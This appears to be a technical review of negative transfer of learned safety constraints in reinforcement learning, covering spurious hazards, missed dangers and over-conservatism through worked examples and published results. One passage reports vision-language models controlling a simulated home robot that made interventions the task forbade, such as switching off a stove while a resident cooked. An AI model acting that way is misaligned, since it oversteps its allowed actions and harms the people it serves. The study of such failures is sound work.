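# Negative Transfer of Learned Safety Constraints: Spurious Hazards, Over-Conservatism and Missed Dangers

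## Safety constraints, costs and their transfer between tasks

Suppose a household robot learns what to avoid in one kitchen, and its owner then moves it to another. In the old kitchen, a person guided the robot through fetching plates and putting away pans. The person always walked round the left side of the table, never reached over the gas flame, and kept off a red mat where a hot kettle stood. From this, the robot inferred where it must not go and what it must not touch. In the new kitchen, the red mat lies in front of the sink with nothing on it, the only way to the plates is along the right side of the table, and the stove is a flat black hob with no flame. The robot may refuse to cross the mat or pass the table, though both are harmless. It may also put a plastic bowl on the hot hob.

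Learning in the old kitchen is the source task, and working in the new one is the target task. The robot carries a constraint from the first to the second. A constraint is a rule that forbids certain states or actions, or limits their total cost. The empty mat is a spurious hazard, which is something harmless that the constraint forbids, and the hob is a missed danger, which is something harmful that it allows.

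Safety rules are hard for a programmer to write by hand. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, point out that anyone can tell when a robot has fallen over or dropped something, but it is difficult to list all the conditions that lead to these failures. Some rules also change with circumstances. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of cars merging on a highway, where the safe gap depends on speed, traffic and weather.

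### Rewards, costs and limits

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a reward r(s, a) for each action in each state, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. These probabilities are the dynamics of the task. In the kitchen, a state might record where the robot and the pans are and which burners are on. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its expected reward is

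J(π, r) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where t counts time steps and the discount factor γ, usually a little below one, makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy that makes J(π, r) large by trying actions and observing what follows.

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function c(s, a), kept separate from the reward, and a limit d. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace it to Eitan Altman's work of 1999 and describe it as the common framework for safe reinforcement learning. The agent has to

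maximise J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ d,

where J(π, c) is the same discounted sum with costs in place of rewards. A task can have several costs, each with its own limit.

The cost can be as simple as 1 for touching a hot burner and 0 for everything else, or it can be graded. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated cars to change lanes and uses a graded cost for following too closely. The cost is zero while the gap in seconds exceeds a threshold, and it rises towards one as the gap closes. With a threshold of two seconds, a car at 20 metres per second needs a gap of 40 metres to avoid a cost, and a gap of 30 metres gives a cost of 0.25.

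If costs are never negative and the limit d is zero, the constraint is hard, and the agent must never enter a state or take an action that carries a cost. A positive d makes the constraint soft, so the limit applies only to the average cost. Ignoring discounting, a limit of 0.01 burns per run permits an average of one burn in a hundred runs, however bad that burn is.

It helps to know where the cost comes from. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the policy visits each state and action, with later visits discounted:

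ρ_π(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

Total cost is then a weighted sum, J(π, c) = Σ ρ_π(s, a) c(s, a), and the same holds for reward. (Many authors multiply ρ by 1 − γ so that it adds up to one; the sum must then be divided by 1 − γ to recover J.) For transfer, a mistake in the cost function therefore matters only along routes the agent takes or would take without it. For example, a spurious hazard has no effect in a corner that no errand reaches, but it can stop all work if it lies across the only doorway.

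Most algorithms do not handle the limit directly. They use the Lagrangian form, which turns the cost into a penalty:

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π: J(π, r) − λ (J(π, c) − d).

For any fixed multiplier λ, the agent faces an ordinary task with reward r(s, a) − λ c(s, a), where r is the original reward and c is the cost. Kushwaha and colleagues describe λ as a price. If a short cut across a wet floor gains 3 units of reward and incurs 1 unit of cost, an agent with λ = 2 takes it and an agent with λ = 4 walks round. During training the algorithm raises λ while the policy exceeds the cost limit and lowers it when the policy is below the limit. This adjustment matters because, as *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes, optimising with a fixed weight is generally not equivalent to solving the constrained problem. The right λ depends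 on the task's rewards and dynamics.

### Where a learned constraint comes from, and what can change

In inverse constraint learning, also called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, an agent learns a constraint from demonstrations by an expert who respects it. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with two bridges in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The reward favours the quicker, lower bridge, but the expert takes the upper one because in the real world a lion occupies the lower bridge. The learner's simulator contains no lion, but the learner can still infer that something is wrong with the lower bridge, since the expert gave up reward to avoid it.

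The other source of constraints is a record of violations. Srinivasan and colleagues let an agent practise in a setting where failures are tolerable, such as a simulator, with a signal that marks each unsafe state. The agent uses its failures to learn a cost critic, which estimates the chance that an action will end in failure. In the target task, it rejects actions for which this estimate is too high. The researchers report substantially fewer falls and drops than earlier methods, and faster learning, in simulated navigation, four-legged walking and handling objects with a five-fingered hand. Benefits like these are why people transfer safety knowledge between tasks despite the risk.

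Four things can differ between the source task and the target task.

- **The reward.** The robot fetched plates before and now has to mop. In the lane-changing work of Huang, Li and colleagues, the source task pays the car simply for moving, while the target task pays for speed and for reaching the right lane, and penalises collisions.
- **The dynamics.** The new robot is heavier, or the floor is slippery. *SPiDR* (2025) deals with the move from a simulator to a real machine, where a policy trained entirely in simulation has to keep to the same cost limit under different physics.
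- **The appearance.** The stove is as hot as ever but looks like a black sheet of glass.
- **The hazards present.** The new home has a toddler, or a gas leak, and the old one had neither.

Experiments often hold some of these fixed. Srinivasan and colleagues let rewards, dynamics and starting positions change, but their formal setting keeps the same states, actions and signal for what counts as unsafe, any of which could differ for the robot in the new kitchen.

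For classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a change in which inputs appear from a change in the right answer for a given input. The black hob is a new input, and a robot could in principle notice that it has never seen one. The change in the red mat is harder to notice, because the mat looks exactly as it did before but the correct answer has switched from "keep off" to "harmless".

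### Negative transfer

Negative transfer, in its general sense, is the case in which reusing what an agent or model learned in a source task makes the target task go worse than starting without it. Zhang and colleagues date the first study of it in machine learning to 2005. The formal definition came later, from Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*. Take a learning algorithm A, source data S and target data T, and let R be the expected error in the target task. Transfer is negative when

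R(A(S, T)) > R(A(∅, T)),

where ∅ means that the algorithm gets no source data at all. The difference between the two sides is the negative transfer gap.

The definition uses the same algorithm on both sides to isolate the effect of the source data. If A using source data were compared with the best possible method trained on target data alone, a poor result might only reflect a weak algorithm. Negative transfer also depends on how strong the target-only baseline is. Wang and colleagues observe that with no labelled target data the baseline is so weak that transfer seldom does worse, whereas with plenty of labelled data even a slightly different source can hurt. A robot on its first day in a new kitchen has almost no target data. Without transfer it would not know what burns, so even a badly flawed constraint may make it safer.

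In *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) kept a robot-arm policy fixed and trained a small add-on network on two tasks to correct its movements. With the add-on, the success rate on those two tasks reached 93.5%. On 18 tasks it had not trained on, the rate was 1.0%, compared with 23.3% for the policy alone. Paired runs on these 18 tasks showed that the corrections turned failure into success in 0.5% of episodes and success into failure in 22.8%. The study concerns manual skill and involves no safety constraints, so its figures do not apply to such constraints. But I think it is fair to say that excellent results in the source task do not guarantee that any learned add-on will work in the next one.

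For reinforcement learning, *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws the line in a similar place: transfer is positive if the agent improves on some metric compared with learning from scratch, and negative if outside knowledge delays or hinders its learning. A constrained task has two metrics, though. Write π₁ for the policy that uses the transferred constraint, π₀ for the policy learned without it, and c for the true cost in the target task. Transfer can then do harm through

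lost reward: J(π₀, r) − J(π₁, r), and added cost: J(π₁, c) − J(π₀, c).

Transfer can affect safety and task performance in opposite directions. For example, a robot may burn fewer bowls but no longer reach the plates.

### Two kinds of error

Anything in the target task is either truly safe or truly unsafe, and the learned constraint marks it one way or the other.

| | Marked safe | Marked unsafe |
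|---|---|---|
| **Truly safe** | Correct: the agent can use it | Spurious hazard: the agent loses reward |
| **Truly unsafe** | Missed danger: the agent may cause harm | Correct: the agent avoids it |

In statistical terms, a spurious hazard is a false positive and a missed danger is a false negative. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) count both in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*. Their method estimates the probability that each move in a grid world is forbidden. They count a move as a false positive if it has no true cost but its estimated probability is too high by more than a set margin, and they adapt the same test to moves that do have a cost.

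Other work reports only spurious constraints or only missed ones. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Scobee and Sastry define the false positive rate as the share of inferred constraints that are not real. If a method infers ten constraints and three are spurious, the rate is 30%, whether it missed one real constraint or fifty. In their own example, the method missed some true constraints. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) instead reports missed rules. It trains a model on 50 scenes to pick the applicable rules from a list of 93, then tests it on 50 new scenes from kitchens, homes, offices and laboratories. The model picks rules better than a search by similarity of meaning, but its recall, the share of applicable rules it finds, remains limited, and each rule it misses could mean a missed danger.

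An agent that perfectly obeys a learned hard constraint never does anything marked unsafe, so all of its true cost comes from missed dangers (the bottom-left cell of the table). Spurious hazards remove options, which can lower the best achievable reward but never raise it. The resulting loss is over-conservatism. Missed dangers add options, so they can raise the reward, as when the robot saves time by reaching across the hob. A constraint with both faults may therefore produce an ordinary reward, because the gains from dangerous shortcuts offset the losses from unnecessary detours.

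Counting violations has the more obvious flaw, since a robot that stands still in the doorway commits none. Anwar and colleagues found a version of this problem when they transferred constraints between simulated robots. A four-legged "ant" learned from demonstrations to stay out of one side of its world. They then imposed the learned constraint on an ant with two disabled legs and on a simple point robot whose task was to move in a circle. With constraints from two comparison methods, the new robots committed no violations, but they earned less reward than an agent trained without the constraint, even though each run ended at the first violation. Anwar and colleagues conclude that both methods forbade too much. One of the two had matched their own method in the source task, so its fault appeared only after the transfer.

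The errors can also occur together. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026) tests caregiving robots in 130 simulated homes. One comparison system often imposed false constraints between objects and stopped at nonexistent barriers, while ignoring the people in the room. When constraints were removed altogether, the arm often moved dangerously close to a person or hit one.

An agent's balance between the two errors may also change when it moves to a different house. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, as controllers of a simulated home robot. A smoke alarm in the simulation could mean a fire, an overheating pan, a faulty sensor or somebody making dinner. Of 122 failed episodes, 42 included an intervention that the task forbade and 16 lacked one that it required. One model, Gemma 4 31B, made no forbidden interventions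 in the main house, where it failed by doing too little. In ten other homes it made them in 15 episodes, and it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking in seven of the eight homes that included that situation. Testing only in the main house would have missed these forbidden interventions. The result is only an analogy for negative transfer, because the models worked from written instructions and had no learned constraint to transfer.

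## Inferring a constraint from safe demonstrations

Inverse constraint learning generalises the inference from the two bridges. If a course of action would have earned more reward but the expert didn't take it, it is probably forbidden. In the old kitchen, the person could have shelved the pans sooner by reaching over the gas flame, yet always walked round. The robot can treat this as evidence that reaching over flames is forbidden. It has no comparable evidence about the gap behind the fridge, because nobody had a reason to go there.

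The inference depends on knowing what the expert was trying to achieve. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, so methods generally assume that the learner can observe the reward. They then look for the smallest set of constraints that best explains the data. Requiring the smallest set matters a great deal for transfer, because the best explanation would otherwise contain far too many constraints.

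### Maximum-likelihood constraint inference

An early method by Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) sampled routes that earned more reward than the demonstrated ones and looked for the constraint along them. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry object that this yields candidate constraints without a principled way to rank them. They rank candidates by how probable each would make the demonstrations.

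For this they need a model of the expert. They assume someone who is noisily optimal, which means that better runs are more likely than worse ones but no permitted run is impossible. Write ξ for a whole run, R(ξ) for its total reward and C for a set of forbidden states and actions. Then

P(ξ | C) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Z(C) if ξ respects C, and 0 otherwise.

The number β describes how closely the expert sticks to the best run, from random behavior at β = 0 to nearly perfect behavior when β is large. Z(C) is the sum of exp(β R(ξ)) over all the runs that C permits, and it makes the probabilities add up to one.

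The demonstrations and the reward are given, so a constraint C that allows every demonstration affects their likelihood only through Z(C). The most likely such constraint is the one that makes Z(C) smallest, which means it removes the runs that an unconstrained expert would most probably have chosen.

Removing any run makes Z(C) smaller, so, as Scobee and Sastry point out, an unrestricted search will always forbid every state and action that does not appear in the demonstrations. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021), which extends the method to random environments, has the same tendency. It gives each constrained state a threshold, with lower values being stricter, and picks the lowest threshold that does not rule out any demonstration.

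### A worked example with three routes

Suppose that three routes lead to a goal. Route A pays 10, route B pays 9 and route C pays 5. The learner sees ten demonstrations, and all ten take B. With β = 1, the model gives these figures, using natural logarithms:

| Forbidden routes | Chance of B in one demonstration | Log-likelihood of all ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.268 | −13.18 |
| C | 0.269 | −13.13 |
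| A | 0.982 | −0.18 |
| A and C | 1 | 0 |

Forbidding A explains the demonstrations almost completely. An unconstrained expert would take A most of the time, so ten runs without it are strong evidence of a constraint on A. Forbidding C as well raises the log-likelihood slightly, from −0.18 to 0, although nothing suggests that C is dangerous. Its reward is much lower than B's, which is enough to explain why the expert avoids it.

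This mistake has no visible effect in the source task, because an agent that may not use A takes B whether or not it may use C. If both A and B are closed in the target task, an agent that carries over only the constraint on A takes C and earns 5. An agent that carries over both constraints has no permitted route, so it stays where it is and earns nothing. An agent with no learned constraint would also have taken C and earned 5, so transferring both constraints loses 5 units of reward and prevents no harm.

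A penalty for each forbidden route can fix the example. Forbidding A gains 13.0 log units and also forbidding C gains another 0.18, so any penalty between those values results in only A being forbidden. But the right penalty depends on the amount of data. With a hundred demonstrations of B, both gains are ten times as large, and a penalty of 1, which worked before, no longer prevents C from being forbidden.

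Scobee and Sastry avoid this problem with a different stopping rule. Their algorithm starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that removes the most remaining probability. This greedy search avoids checking every combination, and it removes at least 63% of the probability that the best set of the same size would remove. The algorithm stops when the next constraint would barely improve the match between predicted and observed runs. It measures the match by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how much two probability distributions differ. This divergence does not grow with the number of demonstrations. In the three-route example, forbidding A reduces it by 1.30 and forbidding C reduces it by only 0.018. Most of their experiments use a threshold of 0.1, which would stop the algorithm after it forbids A.

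The example is favourable, though. If C's reward were 8 instead of 5, forbidding it would reduce the divergence by 0.31, and the same threshold would accept C as a constraint. The result also depends on the assumed β. With β = 0.1, the model describes a much less consistent expert, who would take C quite often if it were allowed. Forbidding A then raises the log-likelihood of the ten demonstrations by 5.08, and forbidding C as well raises it by another 5.13. No penalty can now select A alone, because any penalty large enough to keep C out of the constraint set also keeps A out.

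More demonstrations help if the expert's choice of route actually varies. With A forbidden and β back at 1, route C should appear in about one of every 56 runs under the model, and a single such run would permanently rule out a constraint on C. On a 9-by-9 grid, Scobee and Sastry found that additional demonstrations reduced the share of false constraints. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the learned constraints matched the observed runs closely but many were false, so a close fit to the source task is weak evidence that a constraint is correct.

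They also recorded 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on a floor divided into cells one foot square. They derived the reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm detected the obstacle in the middle, but it also marked three free cells and missed some of the obstacle's cells. A lower threshold might have caught the missing cells but also marked more free ones. Neither error matters much for a robot that only repeats the volunteers' walk, but a robot that has to fetch something from one of the three wrongly marked cells will not enter it.

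### Learning the constraint with a neural network

Continuous states, such as a robot's position and joint angles, can't be checked one by one. Anwar and colleagues replace the list of forbidden states with a neural network ζ(s, a), which outputs a number near 1 if action a is permitted in state s and near 0 if it is forbidden. The higher the product of these numbers over all the steps of a run, the more the run counts as permitted.

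Training alternates between two steps. First, a reinforcement learning agent looks for a policy that earns a high reward under the current constraint. Then the network is updated so that its output rises along the expert's runs and falls along the agent's runs. If the agent takes a shortcut that the expert avoided, the output falls along that shortcut, and the agent has to find another route in the next round. Training ends when the agent's runs look like the expert's.

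When the expert and the agent both visit a state, the network receives opposing updates for it. Liu and colleagues warn that this conflict can slow training and lead the network to mark safe states as forbidden. A state visited by neither contributes nothing to the update, so the network's output there is an extrapolation.

The counterpart of the penalty per constraint is an extra term in the training objective,

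−δ Σ | 1 − ζ(τ) |,

where the sum runs over expert and agent runs τ, ζ(τ) is the product for the run, and δ is a fixed weight below one. The term rewards the network for calling runs permitted unless the data give it a reason not to. Like the penalty in the three-route example, it has to be strong enough to keep out harmless routes and weak enough to leave the real hazards in. It also acts only on runs that somebody has taken, so it gives no direct protection to a region that neither the expert nor the agent has entered.

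### The constraint game

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, describe the same inference as a game between two players. A policy player tries to earn reward while respecting the current constraint. A constraint player picks the cost function c, from a class of candidates, that makes the policy look as bad as possible relative to the expert. With π for the learner's policy and π_E for the expert's, the learner has to solve

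maximise J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) − J(π_E, c) ≤ 0 for every candidate c.

The learner must therefore be at least as safe as the expert under every cost function that the constraint player could choose. In practice the players take turns. The policy player solves an ordinary constrained task with the expert's cost as the limit. The constraint player then chooses the c that maximises the average amount by which the learner's cost exceeds the expert's across all policies so far, minus a regularisation term that keeps its choices stable.

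In the three-route example, the learner begins by taking A. The constraint player can create the largest gap by assigning a high cost to A and none to B. The learner then switches to B. Assigning a cost to C would not widen the gap, because neither player's data contain C, so the regularisation term determines C's cost.

Kim and colleagues prove that, if the true constraint is among the candidates, the game produces at least one constraint under which a trained policy earns at least as much reward as the expert. That policy's true cost exceeds the expert's by an amount that shrinks towards zero with more rounds. The guarantee applies only to the task in the demonstrations. "Forbid A" and "forbid A and C" both satisfy it because both lead the learner to B, so the learner would need a different task to distinguish them.

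Their single-task experiments used a simulated four-legged ant with either a speed limit or a straight boundary it must not cross. When they restricted the candidates to linear functions of the relevant speed or position, the game recovered the true limit. A linear function cannot forbid each unvisited spot separately, so the restriction has much the same effect as a penalty on size. It also requires the designer to know in advance that speed or position is what matters. When they added random noise to the expert's actions, the game no longer recovered the exact limit. The learned policy still earned more reward than the expert and was just as safe, so good behaviour in the source task did not require the right constraint.

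### Why random exploration makes the constraint stricter

Many reinforcement learning algorithms encourage exploration by adding a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. Anwar and colleagues also need the bonus to make the agent's runs follow the noisily optimal model on which the likelihood depends.

Kim and colleagues explain why the constraint player's easiest way to win is to forbid every state that the expert did not visit. A learner with an entropy bonus has some chance of visiting every reachable state, if its policy class is flexible enough. When the learner visits a state that the expert does not, the constraint player can add a cost there and widen the gap between the learner's cost and the expert's. Adding it has no downside for the constraint player, because the expert never incurs that cost.

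In the three-route example, a learner that has given up A still takes C in 1.8% of runs when its bonus corresponds to β = 1. A cost of 1 on C therefore creates a gap of 0.018. This gap is small but positive, and without a penalty on the cost's size, it is enough incentive to add the cost.

The learned constraint then separates familiar states from unfamiliar ones. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the constraint step as training a classifier to distinguish states that the learner visits from states that the expert visits. This correctly marks a state as unsafe if the expert avoided it because of danger, but it creates a spurious hazard if the expert just had no reason to go there. Kim and colleagues attribute the problem to demonstrations that cover too little of the state space, and their remedy is to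 pool demonstrations from several tasks.

### What happened when the constraint moved to another robot

In the transfer experiment by Anwar and colleagues, the constraints from two comparison methods prevented all violations but left the new robots with less reward than agents that ignored constraints. The true constraint forbade positions more than three units behind the ant's starting point. The researchers chose this limit because the ant moves backwards more easily than forwards, so an unconstrained ant would violate it. One comparison method used an ordinary classifier trained to distinguish the expert's runs from an unconstrained agent's. The other adapted generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a network learns to distinguish the agent from the expert while the agent learns to make them harder to distinguish. The researchers added the network's output to the known reward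 as a penalty.

On the original ant, the adversarial method did as well as their own method, while the plain classifier did much worse. They retrained the constraint on position alone for the point robot, which has no legs or joints. Only their own constraint let the new robots reach expert-level reward.

A constraint could pass on the ant and fail on the point robot if it forbids everything away from the expert ant's path. It wouldn't affect an ant on that path, but a robot that has to travel in a circle would soon run into the forbidden area.

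It is less clear why their own method did better. The penalty for forbidding too much is a plausible explanation, but the method also differed from the other two in its likelihood-based training, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. Their ablation studies, which switch off parts of a method to see what each contributes, tested two techniques for making training faster and more stable but did not isolate the penalty.

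### Judging safety step by step

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, attribute some of the over-conservatism to multiplying scores across the steps of a run. One unfamiliar step can make the whole run look forbidden. Slight doubts also accumulate: if each of 100 steps scores 0.99, the product is only 0.37. An agent that judges whole runs this way has little reason to return to safe behavior after one doubtful step.

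SafeQIL uses a network φ(s), which estimates the probability that a state belongs to the demonstrations, in place of an explicit constraint. The agent receives mostly the task reward in familiar states and mostly a penalty of log φ(s) in unfamiliar ones. This penalty is −0.7 at a probability of 0.5 and −4.6 at 0.01. The method also discourages the agent from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state above a similar demonstrated step. The agent can still pass through an unfamiliar state if it expects to return to familiar ones.

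Papadopoulos and Vouros tested this on four simulated tasks, each with 40 demonstrations by people using a keyboard. The table gives average reward and then average cost per episode. The unconstrained agent uses soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. VICRL, the method that accompanied *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimates a probability distribution over constraints.

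| Task | Human | Unconstrained | VICRL | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 5.3 / 34.2 |
| Circle within boundaries | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 27.1 / 29.3 |
| Press buttons with a car | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299.3 | −14.1 / 34.7 | −3.8 / 70.1 |
| Push an object with a car | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245.4 | −9.1 / 55.8 | −0.6 / 57.2 |

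SafeQIL had a lower cost than the unconstrained agent in every task, by between 30% and 92%. In the button and pushing tasks it also lost less reward than VICRL, but its reward in both was still below zero, whereas the human demonstrators earned 14.1 and 7.5 with zero cost. The agents were giving up reward while still violating the constraint, so over-conservatism in one place evidently did not make them safe elsewhere. Some of the lost reward in the pushing task has another cause, since even the unconstrained agent earned only 1.5 there.

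Anwar and colleagues' method performed poorly in these tests. In the goal task, one configuration had a cost of 62.6, higher than the unconstrained agent's. Another cut the average cost to 42.8, but its reward fell to −0.5. Success in transferring a single position limit between robots is therefore weak evidence that a method will work in tasks with many obstacles.

None of these four tests changed the task after training. SafeQIL's penalty depends on how closely a state resembles the demonstrations, and in a new kitchen most states would resemble them less. If the robot kept the old network φ, it would be penalized for entering unfamiliar states, dangerous or not.

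### Using better-paying alternatives as evidence

*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) returns to the original idea that an alternative is evidence of a constraint only if it would have earned more reward than the demonstration. Its method, counterfactual KKT, uses only safe demonstrations, first to learn a model of the dynamics and then to extract two kinds of evidence.

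One kind comes from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which any well-behaved constrained optimum satisfies. Let c be positive where the constraint forbids something and zero or negative elsewhere. Leaving out the terms for the dynamics, the conditions at a demonstrated step are

∇r = λ ∇c, with λ ≥ 0 and λ c = 0,

where ∇ denotes the direction and rate of steepest increase. If a small change would have raised the reward, the expert must have been at the edge of the permitted region, with the constraint blocking that change. Away from the edge, λ is zero and the expert should have had no small improvement left to make.

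The other kind comes from imagined alternatives, or counterfactuals. The method takes a stretch of 24 demonstrated steps, generates 64 random variations of the expert's actions, and uses the learned dynamics to predict the results. It keeps the variations whose predicted return, including the value of the final state, is higher than the expert's, and trains the constraint to forbid them. Zhang, Chou and Chiu prove that this is sound if the expert is globally optimal and the predictions are exact, because any alternative with a higher return than the best permitted behaviour must break the constraint somewhere. In the three-route example, A would qualify as evidence but C would not, because C has a lower return than B.

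With learned predictions, at least 92% of the selected alternatives in five simulated locomotion tasks still contained a real violation. But the training step raises the average constraint value over the whole stretch, including any harmless states. In a hopping task, about a quarter of the states in the selected stretches were harmless.

Zhang and colleagues mainly compared counterfactual KKT with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from recorded data but needs extra runs that may be unsafe. In four small mazes, they measured the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. The average was 0.707 for counterfactual KKT and 0.425 for ICSDICE. In the locomotion tasks, average violations were 34.6% to 96.8% lower with counterfactual KKT than with ICSDICE. Reward was higher in two of the five tasks and lower in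 the other three.

Their ablation study is more informative about over-conservatism. They took a separate set of recorded steps and measured the share that each version of the constraint would allow:

| Task and limit | True constraint | Counterfactuals only | KKT only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 77.4% | 0% | 99.2% | 68.1% |
| Ant, joint speeds | 63.2% | 0% | 89.0% | 52.8% |
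| Hopper, foot angle | 45.3% | 0% | 58.6% | 24.1% |
| Half-cheetah, position | 51.2% | 0% | 39.4% | 36.0% |
| Walker, forward speed | 25.9% | 0% | 69.2% | 20.3% |

When trained with counterfactuals alone, the constraint rejected every step in every task. The network had learned to rank dangerous states above safe ones reasonably well, but its training did not set the threshold for rejecting a step. Under this constraint, the half-cheetah, a two-legged simulated runner, had no violations but a return of −3, compared with 2,338 under the full method. Training with the KKT conditions alone made the constraint too permissive in four of the five tasks, because those conditions apply only to the expert's own steps and do little to restrict the constraint elsewhere.

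On average, the full method came closest to the true share of allowed steps, but it allowed fewer steps than the true constraint in all five tasks. For the hopper, at least 21% of the recorded steps were safe but rejected. The evaluation kept the reward and dynamics of the source task, where the agent could often do well without those steps, but an agent with a different task might need them.

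## What demonstrations leave undetermined

A company's delivery vans carry gas cylinders, which can break loose if a van goes faster than 50 miles per hour. An agent learns from drivers who work on bumpy town streets. On these streets, a drive at v miles per hour earns a reward of 60v − v², which balances time against fuel and wear. Every driver goes at 30, the speed with the highest reward. The agent knows this reward and looks for a speed limit that explains the driving.

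Every limit from 30 upwards explains it equally well. Drivers with a limit of 35, 50 or 90 would all go at 30, and so would drivers with no limit. The company then puts the agent to work on a motorway, where a drive earns 140v − v² and the best speed without a limit is 70. Now the choice matters:

| Limit the agent adopts | Speed on the motorway | Reward | Excess over the safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
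| 30 | 30 | 3,300 | 0 |
| 50 (the true limit) | 50 | 4,500 | 0 |
| None | 70 | 4,900 | 20 |

With a limit of 30, the speeds between 30 and 50 are spurious hazards, and avoiding them reduces the agent's reward by 1,200 units. With no limit, every speed above 50 is a missed danger.

Neither a better learning algorithm nor more drives at 30 can solve this problem. Suppose one company's load is safe only up to 30 and another's is safe at any speed. On the town streets, their drivers produce identical recordings. An algorithm that uses only the recordings and the reward gives both companies the same answer, so it is wrong for at least one of them.

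### Inactive constraints

A constraint is active when the expert is on its boundary and inactive when the expert is strictly inside it. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker condition of complementary slackness, λc = 0, requires the multiplier λ of an inactive constraint to be zero. For example, if the speed limit is 50 and the expert drives at 30 in town, then c = v − 50 = −20, so λ must be 0.

The multiplier measures how much reward the expert would gain if the constraint were slightly looser. Town drivers would gain nothing from a limit of 51, so their behaviour does not reveal that the limit is 50. Motorway drivers would keep to 50 even though each extra mile per hour would earn them about 40 more units of reward. Their multiplier is 40, and a single drive would reveal the limit.

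Zhang and colleagues show that an active constraint can be learned from very little data. They gave their learner one expert run per task and the form of the constraint, leaving only one number unknown. For a simulated quadcopter, the learner recovered the true value of 64 exactly, and for the half-cheetah it put a position limit at −2.98 instead of −3. It put the ant's limit at −2.05 instead of −3, which forbids almost one unit of safe ground. Zhang and colleagues link this error to ant demonstrations that fit the optimality conditions less well.

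Variation among real drivers does little to reveal a speed limit well above their usual speeds. Suppose that town speeds scatter around 30 with a standard deviation of 5. Even without a limit, only about one drive in 32,000 would exceed 50, so the absence of such drives is very weak evidence of a limit there. An unrestricted maximum-likelihood method would set the limit at the fastest speed observed, which is typically about 42 after a hundred drives and about 49 after ten thousand. These figures are almost the same whether or not a limit of 50 exists, so the learned limit mostly reflects the number of drives.

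When the data leave the limit open, a convention in the method has to settle it. Counterfactual KKT includes a term that penalises constraints that are far from active on all the expert's data. In the van example, this term alone would choose 30. By contrast, *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the whole set of cost functions that fit an expert but keeps to the smallest constraint, adding cost only to actions that would have earned more than the expert's choice. Driving at 30 earns more in town than any other speed, so this rule allows them all. Given the same drives, the first convention makes the van needlessly cautious on the motorway, while the second results in it doing 70.

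### Which dangers a demonstration can prove

The van's constraint is a single number, but a constraint can also be a forbidden region of unknown shape. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) worked out which parts of such a region a learner can prove unsafe. They describe a task by a quantity to minimise, such as path length, so a lower value means a higher reward. The learner is given this quantity, the dynamics, the start and the goal. As in counterfactual KKT, it assumes that any route that follows the dynamics from start to goal and has a lower value than the demonstration is unsafe somewhere.

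The method finds such routes by hit-and-run sampling. It starts with one route that scores better than the demonstration on the task's objective, then repeatedly changes it by a random amount in a random direction, keeping it better-scoring and physically possible. It then divides the space into cells and looks for a way to label them so that every cell on a demonstrated route is safe and every better-scoring route contains at least one unsafe cell. To test a cell, it labels that cell safe and checks whether the other cells can still be labelled to meet both conditions. If they can't, the cell is guaranteed unsafe.

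A route that scores better on the task objective than a demonstration may reveal little about which cells are unsafe. If it crosses four unexplored cells, any of them could be unsafe, and the route rules out only one of the sixteen possible labellings, the one that marks all four safe. If it differs from a safe demonstration in just one cell, that cell must be unsafe. The method therefore also samples small changes to parts of a demonstration.

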